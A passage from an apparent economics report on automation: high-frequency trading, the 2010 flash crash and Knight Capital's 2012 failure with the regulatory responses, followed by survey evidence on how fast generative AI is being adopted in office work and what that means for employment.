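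A firm can therefore afford to spend a lot on speed, but its advantage lasts only until its rivals buy the same equipment. The invented figures below show one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, after equipment costs.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 10 | 4 |
| Firm buys speed | 13 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm makes $3 million more by buying speed, so the value of waiting, V, has turned negative. The rival faces the same choice, so both buy speed and each earns $7 million instead of the $10 million each would have earned if both had stayed slow.

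Real trading data fit this account. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied the E-mini, an electronically traded Chicago contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In seconds when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the next 20. In a 2015 paper, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms therefore had no reason to stop trying to be first. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which saved three thousandths of a second on a round trip.

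### What investors gained

The best evidence that automation helped investors comes from a small change at the NYSE in 2003, before Regulation NMS. Clerks had been updating the exchange's displayed prices by hand, and software took over for a few groups of shares at a time. This helped trading programs, which need current prices. Because the change reached some shares months before others, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) could separate its effect from other changes in the market. They used the number of electronic messages per $100 of trading as a measure of algorithmic activity. More algorithmic activity led to narrower spreads in the shares of large companies, and to displayed prices that reflected new information sooner. They found no clear benefit for smaller companies.

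Their data came from a period when markets were mostly calm or rising, and they left open whether algorithms would be as helpful in a falling market. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told Congress in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010) that many large investors had later reported lower trading costs to the agency. Others complained that people willing to trade with them tended to disappear.

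### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The most detailed official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, in which people entered some of the orders, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

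The instruction was risky because the program's own sales could increase the volume that set its pace. Let *V* be the number of contracts traded in a minute and *B* the number that would have traded anyway. If each contract the program sells leads to *h* trades, as other firms buy it and sell it on, then

*V* this minute = *B* + 0.09 · *h* · *V* last minute

and volume settles at

*V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09*h*)

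The program always sells 9 percent of total trading volume, so it sells faster as other firms pass its contracts around, even if few of them want to keep any. If each contract it sells leads to one trade, volume ends up about 10 percent above normal. With five trades per contract, volume reaches 1.8 times normal, and with ten it reaches ten times normal. With twelve, it keeps growing.

High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and began selling them at 2:41. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped 1.7 percent in those seconds, and offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

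At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash alone, and the withdrawal of buyers mattered at least as much.

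The pause did not apply to individual shares, which reached their worst prices after it. Many trading programs had shut themselves down, as their designers intended, so that people could check whether the prices were real. Some orders to sell could then be matched only with "stub quotes", token offers that market makers posted because they had to quote some price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40.

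The cause of the crash is still disputed. The mutual fund's program accounted for less than half of the net selling by long-term investors during the fall. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large fake orders that pushed prices down that day. He pleaded guilty the following year, though the official account had not mentioned him. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Most of the programs involved seem to have worked as their owners intended, so testing each one alone might not have revealed the danger.

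### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure, by contrast, began with a mistake at one firm, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. On 1 August 2012 its computers accidentally bought and sold 397 million shares, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and nobody checked whether Power Peg still worked without it. For a new NYSE programme starting on 1 August 2012, Knight wrote code meant to replace Power Peg, which used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.

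A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares in about 45 minutes, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

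Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- From 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders.
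- The main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen. It did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the problem while the router was running, and removed the new code from the seven good servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A second technician checking the servers could have prevented the loss.

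### Why the rule did not stop Knight

Brokers already had a legal duty to prevent accidents like this one. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required them to have controls that blocked mistaken orders, and orders above a set financial limit, before they reached an exchange. The SEC had worked out an example in which a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second for two minutes before anyone noticed, placing 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

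The market access rule took effect for most purposes in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) explains that brokers had until 30 November to introduce the financial limits because many had none and said they were complicated to build. Eight months after that deadline, Knight still had no firm-wide limit that would automatically stop orders.

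Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of the firm's systems left out important trading desks for months, so later reviewers spent much of their time correcting it. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

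The rule relied on each broker to judge its own controls and on its chief executive to certify them once a year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that it mistakenly said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. No outsider had to test the router before Knight used it. In October 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, more than two years after most of it took effect. A larger fine might not have changed much, since Knight already risked losing far more in an accident and still had not built better controls.

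### Halts and price bands

A person can't stop a program that does its damage in seconds, so exchanges also needed safeguards that worked automatically. In June 2010, about six weeks after the crash, they began halting trading in large companies' shares if the price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. These halts came after a bad trade had already happened. Price bands, which replaced them from April 2013, block the trade in advance. If *P* is the average price over the previous five minutes and *b* the width of the band,

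lowest allowed price = *P* · (1 − *b*)

highest allowed price = *P* · (1 + *b*)

With a band of 5 percent, a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, which gives people time to step in. The bands are wider for cheaper shares and at the start and end of the day, according to the SEC.

Price bands would have prevented the one-penny trades of May 2010, but they do little to limit losses like Knight's. Its orders were spread over 154 companies, and it could have lost a great deal while most of their share prices stayed within the bands. Automatic halts can also add to disorder. On 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower, the bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares not trading, traders struggled to value the funds that held them.

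### How long each safeguard took

The last column below measures the oversight lag from October 2006, when the NYSE began fully automated trading. The technology was then in wide use on both main US stock markets.

| Safeguard | Proposed | In operation | Time from proposal | Oversight lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts in single shares | May 2010 | June 2010 | 1 month | 3 years 8 months |
| Market access rule, most controls | January 2010 | July 2011 | 1 year 6 months | 4 years 9 months |
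| Market access rule, financial limits | January 2010 | November 2011 | 1 year 10 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Price bands | April 2011 | April 2013 | 2 years | 6 years 6 months |
| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | November 2015 | 2 years 8 months | 9 years 1 month |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | June 2020 | 10 years 1 month | 13 years 8 months |

If the count started in January 2010, when the SEC reported that high-frequency traders did about half or more of all trading, every lag would be three years and three months shorter, and the halts would have come after five months.

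The SEC proposed the market access rule before the crash, so it was not simply reacting to accidents. But the crash clearly sped up the introduction of trading halts, which used rules and systems the exchanges could change quickly. Price bands required every exchange to agree on a common plan. The SEC published the plan in April 2011 and approved it in May 2012, and their start was then delayed from February to April 2013. The bands officially remained an experiment until April 2019.

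Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading systems to test their technology, keep backups and report serious faults to the SEC. It replaced a voluntary scheme that dated from 1989. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

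The consolidated audit trail is a single record of every order, from the customer who placed it to the final trade. Regulators had no such record in 2010. Schapiro told Congress that to find out who was behind a trade, they had to send requests from one firm to the next, which could take days or weeks. Their full account of that year's crash, which lasted minutes, took almost five months. The SEC left the exchanges to build the system together. They argued over its cost and the security of customers' data, and in 2019 they replaced the company they had hired to build it. Brokers began sending their records in June 2020, and the last parts of the system, which identify customers, were not complete until 2024.

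## How fast generative AI has entered office and professional work

Trading firms bought fast software for one job, so it was fairly clear which of them had automated. Adoption of generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, is harder to measure because anyone with a web browser can use it. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for recipes counts as a user, and so does a company that lets an AI program answer all its customers' emails. The table therefore lists four measures separately.

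| What it counts | Earlier figure (percent) | Newest figure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| American adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6 (August 2024) | 61.8 (May 2026) |
| American workers who use it for their job | 33.3 (August 2024) | 45.2 (May 2026) |
| American employers that use any kind of AI in their business | 17 (November 2025) | 24 (October 2026) |
| Conversations in which someone hands a whole task to the chatbot Claude | 27 (late 2024) | 39 (August 2025) |

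The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the quarterly survey behind the first two rows. FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, publishes their results in two tables, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Esposito and Zhang report the third row from a Census Bureau survey. The fourth comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Only the fourth row concerns AI doing a task instead of a person, and it gives a share of conversations with one chatbot, not a share of working time.

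### How much workers use it

Many American workers use generative AI, but only for a small share of their work. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of workers surveyed by Bick, Blandin and Deming in the second quarter of 2026 had used it for work in the previous week. It helped with 6.3 percent of all work hours and, by workers' own estimates, saved 2.2 percent. That saving is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, or a little over two hours for each person who used it that week.

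Other surveys give quite different shares. Gallup found in February 2026 that half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally and 28 percent used it daily or weekly, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Pew Research Center put the share at only about one in five in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares one recent survey that shows a fall with others that show rises. Bick, Blandin and Deming recruit people online, which might over-represent keen computer users, but their figures for ChatGPT closely match those from a survey that chose people by postal address. Their series is probably the best guide to the trend.

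Adoption in the United States is not typical of the world. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 36.8 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, with use above 75 percent among students and at 14 percent among people aged 55 to 75, according to ITIF (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use above 50 percent in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Appel and colleagues found that Israel's share of Claude use was 7 times its share of the working-age population, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria.

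### Why estimates for firms run from 24 to 90 percent

The Census Bureau sends its survey to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17 percent because the new question also covered work such as marketing and accounting.

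On 19 October 2026, the survey also began using the term "Super Intelligence or SI", the US government's new name for AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses that didn't know whether they used it then rose to 13.9 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The 24 percent figure predates the change.

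Other surveys of firms give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census Bureau's results with those from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, a business payments company.

| Source | Who it covers | What counts as adoption | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
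| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US employers of all sizes | Use in the past two weeks | 24 |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US employers with at least 250 staff | Use in the past two weeks | 41 |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US business customers | Paying for an AI product that month | 56 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use | 69 |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90 |

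The estimates differ mostly because they sample different firms. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 30,000, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that seems to be Ramp's figure, which covers only Ramp's customers.

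The Census series is the best match for the historical ones because it measures the share of organisations in a representative sample that use a technology, much as the hospital surveys did for electronic records. If every employer eventually uses AI, a logistic curve fitted to the figures has a growth rate of about 0.5 a year under either wording, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent of eventual users would take about nine years. If only half of employers ever use it, the rise would take seven or eight. American hospitals took about eight years with a large subsidy, and the historical norm is 15 or more.

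It is hard to know which ceiling is right. Firms' short-term plans have been fairly reliable so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, 24 percent were using it. But the executives in Stanford's monitor, surveyed in seven countries in mid-2026, expected only another 4 percent of firms to start using AI over the next three years.

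The figures for California's tomatoes and AT&T's telephones measure how much of the work machines did, but no comparable figure exists for AI. The nearest is the 6.3 percent of work hours that AI assists, and people are still working in all of those hours.

### Handing over whole tasks

Appel and colleagues call a conversation "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion. The share of such conversations rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Together with conversations where people mainly correct Claude's attempts, they make up 49 percent of the total, and Appel and colleagues class both kinds as automation. In the rest, people used Claude to learn something, develop work together with it or check their own work.

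Companies that connect their software directly to Claude automate more than people who type into a chat window. Appel and colleagues counted 77 percent of these companies' uses as automation. A survey of workers could easily miss such uses, since no worker takes part in a task that runs entirely between two computers.

Delegation may have risen because the models improved and needed less correction, which would threaten the jobs of people who do those tasks. Or users may have learned what they can safely delegate, which would make experienced users more valuable. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A "whole task" may also be as small as rewriting a paragraph, and the figures are more than a year old.

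In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the same title (2026). But the share of workers who use AI for a task they do exceeds half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The highest share is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and those workers may still do most of the task themselves.

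### AI, the personal computer and the internet at the same age

How generative AI's spread compares with that of earlier technologies depends on the starting date chosen for each. Esposito and Zhang count from the first products people could use. For personal computers, they take these to be three small computers launched in 1977, and for generative AI, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. The other obvious choice is to count from the product that made each technology common, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet, both columns below count from its commercial opening in 1995.

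| Technology and year | Workers using it at work (percent) | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Computer, 1989 | 37 | 12 | 8 |
| Computer, 1993 | 46 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Internet, 2000 | 26 | 5 | 5 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 33 | 5½ | 2 |
| Generative AI, 2026 | 45 | 7 | 3½ |

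Counting from the release of GPT-2, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet did. Counting from the later starting date, it is well ahead of the internet. The later date seems fairer because hardly any office could have used GPT-2, while the computers of 1977 were on sale in shops.

Generative AI's lead over the personal computer and the internet is larger when home use is included. It reached nearly 40 percent of adults within two years, compared with about five years for the internet and twelve for the PC, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. At work, its early lead over the PC was small. According to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, 28 percent of workers used generative AI on the job two years after ChatGPT's release, while 25 percent used PCs three years after the IBM PC's release.

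Adoption at work has also slowed. About a third of workers took up generative AI in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, but the share rose by only 12 percentage points in the next 21 months. At that recent pace, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 15 years, the same as the historical norm. If adoption passed 10 percent in mid-2023 and all workers eventually use AI, it would reach 90 percent in late 2034, after about 11 years. The S-curve fits these figures badly, so neither estimate is very reliable.

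### Why workers moved before their employers

Offices already had the computers and internet connections needed to use generative AI. Many versions are free or cheap, and people can use them by typing ordinary sentences. A tomato grower had to buy a harvester and find a canner willing to take the fruit, but an analyst can try a chatbot without asking anyone. For one worker, the machine cost and the reorganisation cost in the adoption condition are close to zero.

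Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude for complex work had to supply a lot of background information. They think many firms will first have to organise scattered records or write down what experienced staff know. For a firm adopting AI, as for AT&T when it automated its switchboards, most of the work is in changing everything connected to the task.

Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes also hold firms back. Economists often rank occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could affect. One such measure predicts that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. Among special education teachers, who have more freedom over how they work, 70.9 percent use it, about twice the predicted rate. Across occupations, the exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tested explain 5 to 53 percent of the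 differences in actual use.

Workers also have to learn what the tools are good for. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users who do similar work. Enthusiasts probably start earlier and use it more, so this doesn't prove that experience is the cause. But if it is, existing users will use AI for more of their tasks over the next few years, even if no new firms or workers adopt it.

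### Young workers and total employment

The clearest sign of lost work is among early-career workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI does tasks for people rather than helping people do them. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, repeated the comparison using online career profiles and put the gap at 20 percent by August 2026. The gap for workers of all ages was 7 percent.

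These are relative declines, so they don't mean that a fifth of the young people in such jobs were dismissed. Employers may have hired fewer beginners while other occupations grew. The comparison also depends on ranking occupations correctly. Some studies, including later work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, rank them partly by what people ask chatbots. Bick and colleagues think this is unreliable because the software that sorts the chats usually has no record of the user's occupation. It labelled more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.

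Studies of total employment have found little or no effect from AI. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to AI showed no statistically significant increase in job losses at existing workplaces or in jobs at new ones. Both economists have a commercial interest in the subject because they work at micro1, a company that supplies people to help train AI systems. But they acknowledge that their result is consistent both with AI having no effect on payrolls and with their own model's prediction if AI's benefits spread over seven years. In that case, paid hours would dip by only about a quarter of a percent before recovering.

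The test could miss a fairly large effect. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average lost an extra 1.1 percent of its 2019 employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from losses 2.6 percentage points smaller to losses 4.8 points larger.

Few firms report that AI has changed their employment. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.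 In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

A large effect on a small group can be hard to detect in total employment. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all employees, an effect that reduces their number by 20 percent lowers total employment by only 0.4 percent, and the lost jobs are spread across many industries. Firms can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, so beginners notice the change first. Revelio's 7 percent figure for all ages is harder to reconcile with the null results. If the most exposed occupations held a fifth of all jobs, a 7 percent decline in those occupations would lower total employment by 1.4 percent, unless displaced workers found jobs elsewhere.

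### Call centres and freelance projects

Call centres show that work can shrink in one place while growing in another. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centres worldwide employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, and that the decline had started in rich countries. The next month, The Straits Times reported that contact centres and business-service firms in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by the national industry association's count. The two figures don't cover exactly the same jobs. Companies may also be giving the simplest calls to chatbots and sending more of the rest to cheaper countries, much as white asparagus canning moved from California to Taiwan. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but some of those jobs would probably have moved anyway.

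AI's abilities have changed much faster than any of the employment figures. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, do at least as well as a professional on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

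The 41 percent success rate measures ability, and a client can't turn it into a 41 percent saving, because people have to check every project and redo the 59 percent that fail. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which found that clients still pay people for tasks AI could perform.

The employment studies also describe the effects of older systems. Esposito and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and Revelio's comparison of young workers ends in August, months before Anthropic released the model that scored 41.3 percent.

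## Which of the four triggers now act on cognitive work

Adoption figures show how many people and firms use AI but not why they started. The table lists the evidence each trigger would leave in cognitive work and how strong that evidence was in early December 2026.

| Trigger | Evidence to look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labour shortage | Jobs that stay vacant, pay that rises faster than elsewhere, and employers who buy AI to fill the gap | Real in radiology, weak as a general cause |
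| Quality failure | Human errors or delays that cost the buyer more than they used to | Moderate in software security and scientific review, where AI is part of the cause; thin elsewhere |
| Capital subsidy | Public money that makes AI cheaper for the firms that use it | Weak for users, moderate for companies that build data centres |
| Competitive threat | Heavy spending before any return, by firms that give rivals as the reason | The strongest of the four, but based mostly on what executives say |

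The fall in the price of AI itself fits none of the four, and it has probably mattered more than any of them.

### Radiologists are scarce, but most office workers are not

A labour shortage does not seem to be the main reason employers buy AI, because they are advertising fewer of the jobs that AI can do rather than struggling to fill them. By August 2026, job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI stood 29 percent below those in the least exposed, according to Revelio Labs figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. They also cite a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia of nearly all American job advertisements from 2019 to March 2025. In that study, advertisements for routine jobs fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20 percent.

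AI may have caused some of the fall, so these figures can't show whether employers were short of staff when they first adopted it. But the timing doesn't fit a staff shortage either. American employers had about 12 million unfilled jobs in March 2022, a record in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, when AI tools had become much more useful, the number was below 8 million. The 2022 shortage had eased before most offices had AI tools worth buying, whereas California's tomato growers lost their pickers when a harvester was already on sale.

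Employers may be short of people who can install and supervise AI, which would slow adoption. Employment in AI-related jobs grew by 19 percent between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3 percent in all other jobs.

Radiology, in which doctors interpret medical images, comes closest to the tomato growers' situation. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that American training posts rose by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, but the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12 percent. That increase only just kept pace with the population, which is ageing and needs more scans. In Britain, a 2024 census found 29 percent fewer consultant radiologists than hospitals needed. DI Europe's *Radiology Staffing Shortages* reports that CT and MRI scans there increased by 8 percent that year, while the number of consultants grew by 4.2 percent.

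Radiology posts are also slow to fill. *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, from the staffing firm Medicus, cites an industry survey that found a median of 188 days to fill a post. But the American shortage is not unusual for medicine. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a federal forecast that the supply of radiologists will meet 90 percent of demand in 2038, compared with 88 percent for physicians in general.

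The shortage does seem to be leading hospitals to buy AI. The data company MedScout found that they are buying it to handle more scans, not to replace the people who read them (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). MedScout also found that reimbursement determines which tools spread widely, so a shortage alone is not enough for wide adoption.

These tools don't always save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that disease-detection programs can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a tumour. It finds 9 of the tumours but marks 5 percent of the 990 healthy scans, so the radiologist gets 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones.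 If she still reads every scan and spends two minutes on each alarm, the tool adds almost two hours to her work. It may be worth having for the tumours it finds, but it makes the shortage slightly worse.

Radiologist Andrew Moriarity compared this stage to the early days of self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars did. He expects the savings to come later (Issue Number One, *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated*, 2026).

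Accounting firms also complain of a shortage, and the number of Americans graduating in accounting was falling in the early 2020s. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, the median pay of accountants and auditors rose by 4.7 percent between May 2022 and May 2024, compared with 6.9 percent for all occupations. Firms desperate for accountants would probably have offered them more.

AI could also end a labour shortage that had encouraged its use, because the workers it displaces would add to the supply of labour, and San argues that plentiful labour discourages automation. How much this would slow adoption depends on how fast AI is getting cheaper.

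### Reviewers who can't keep up

Wall Street brokers bought computers after their clerks' errors became too expensive. The nearest equivalents today are in software security and scientific review, where AI has greatly increased the workload of people who check others' work.

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget reported in December that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported,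 but nobody had seen large-scale attacks.

AI made old mistakes in PHP more expensive by making them easier to find. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $1 million, and attackers working without AI have a 1 percent chance each year of finding a way in. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. If AI raises the chance to 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $100,000 a year, and a $40,000-a-year AI audit that was not worth buying before becomes worth buying, provided it finds the flaw before attackers do. E in the adoption condition falls, even though people are making no more mistakes than before.

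AI has given scientific reviewers more to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 before, even though the organisers had limited each author to five papers. When they explained the new rules, they wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They now publish the submissions with the authors' names and require a video of an author explaining the work.

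To get through 1,665 papers in the time that 800 used to take, reviewers would have to spend 52 percent less time on each. More generally, if AI multiplies the number of papers by *g* and cuts the time needed to review each one by a share *s*, then

change in reviewers' workload = *g* · (1 − *s*)

At STOC, *g* is about 2.1. If AI tools saved reviewers 30 percent of their time on each paper, their workload would still grow by almost half. The organisers let reviewers use AI, so the overload AI helped create is also a reason to use more of it. This cycle can continue as long as AI speeds up writing more than checking, which seems likely where a person has to understand a paper before approving it.

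Not all of the extra submissions are a burden, since AI has also helped researchers prove important new results. Automation was only part of the response to the extra work, as it was to the stock exchanges' backlog in 1968. The organisers first rationed the work and held authors accountable for it, while the exchanges closed on Wednesdays to let clerks catch up.

Brokers faced a surge in trades that computers had not caused. In software and science, by contrast, AI both adds to the volume of work and helps people handle it, so quality failure is partly a result of adoption and can't fully explain how adoption began. In other fields, few employers seem to have turned to AI because their staff were making too many mistakes.

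### What the 2025 tax law changed

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software from their taxable income in the first year. The change is permanent and applies to property acquired after 19 January 2025 (IRS, 2026). Companies can also deduct domestic research spending immediately instead of over five years.

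A company would have deducted the cost eventually, so it gains only by getting the money sooner. Let *K* be the price of the equipment, *t* the tax rate, and *z* the value today of a dollar of deductions spread over several years. Then

gain from deducting at once = *t* · *K* · (1 − *z*)

For a company that buys $1 million of servers and pays the 21 percent corporate tax, deducting the full price immediately is worth about $29,000, or 2.9 percent of the price. This assumes an 8 percent interest rate and that the company could otherwise deduct a fifth of the price each year, starting immediately, which makes *z* 0.86. The law itself added only about $17,000 of that, because companies could already deduct 40 percent at once in 2025.

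The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates what share of a new investment's return goes to taxes over the investment's life. The figures below are for corporations with a typical mix of borrowing and shareholders' money. A negative rate means a net subsidy.

| Investment | Rate before the law (percent) | Rate after the law (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8 | 3.3 |
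| Ready-made software | 20.2 | 1.8 |
| Custom software | 13.3 | 1.8 |
| Research and development | −28.5 | −47.2 |
| Training a company's own staff | 1.9 | 1.8 |

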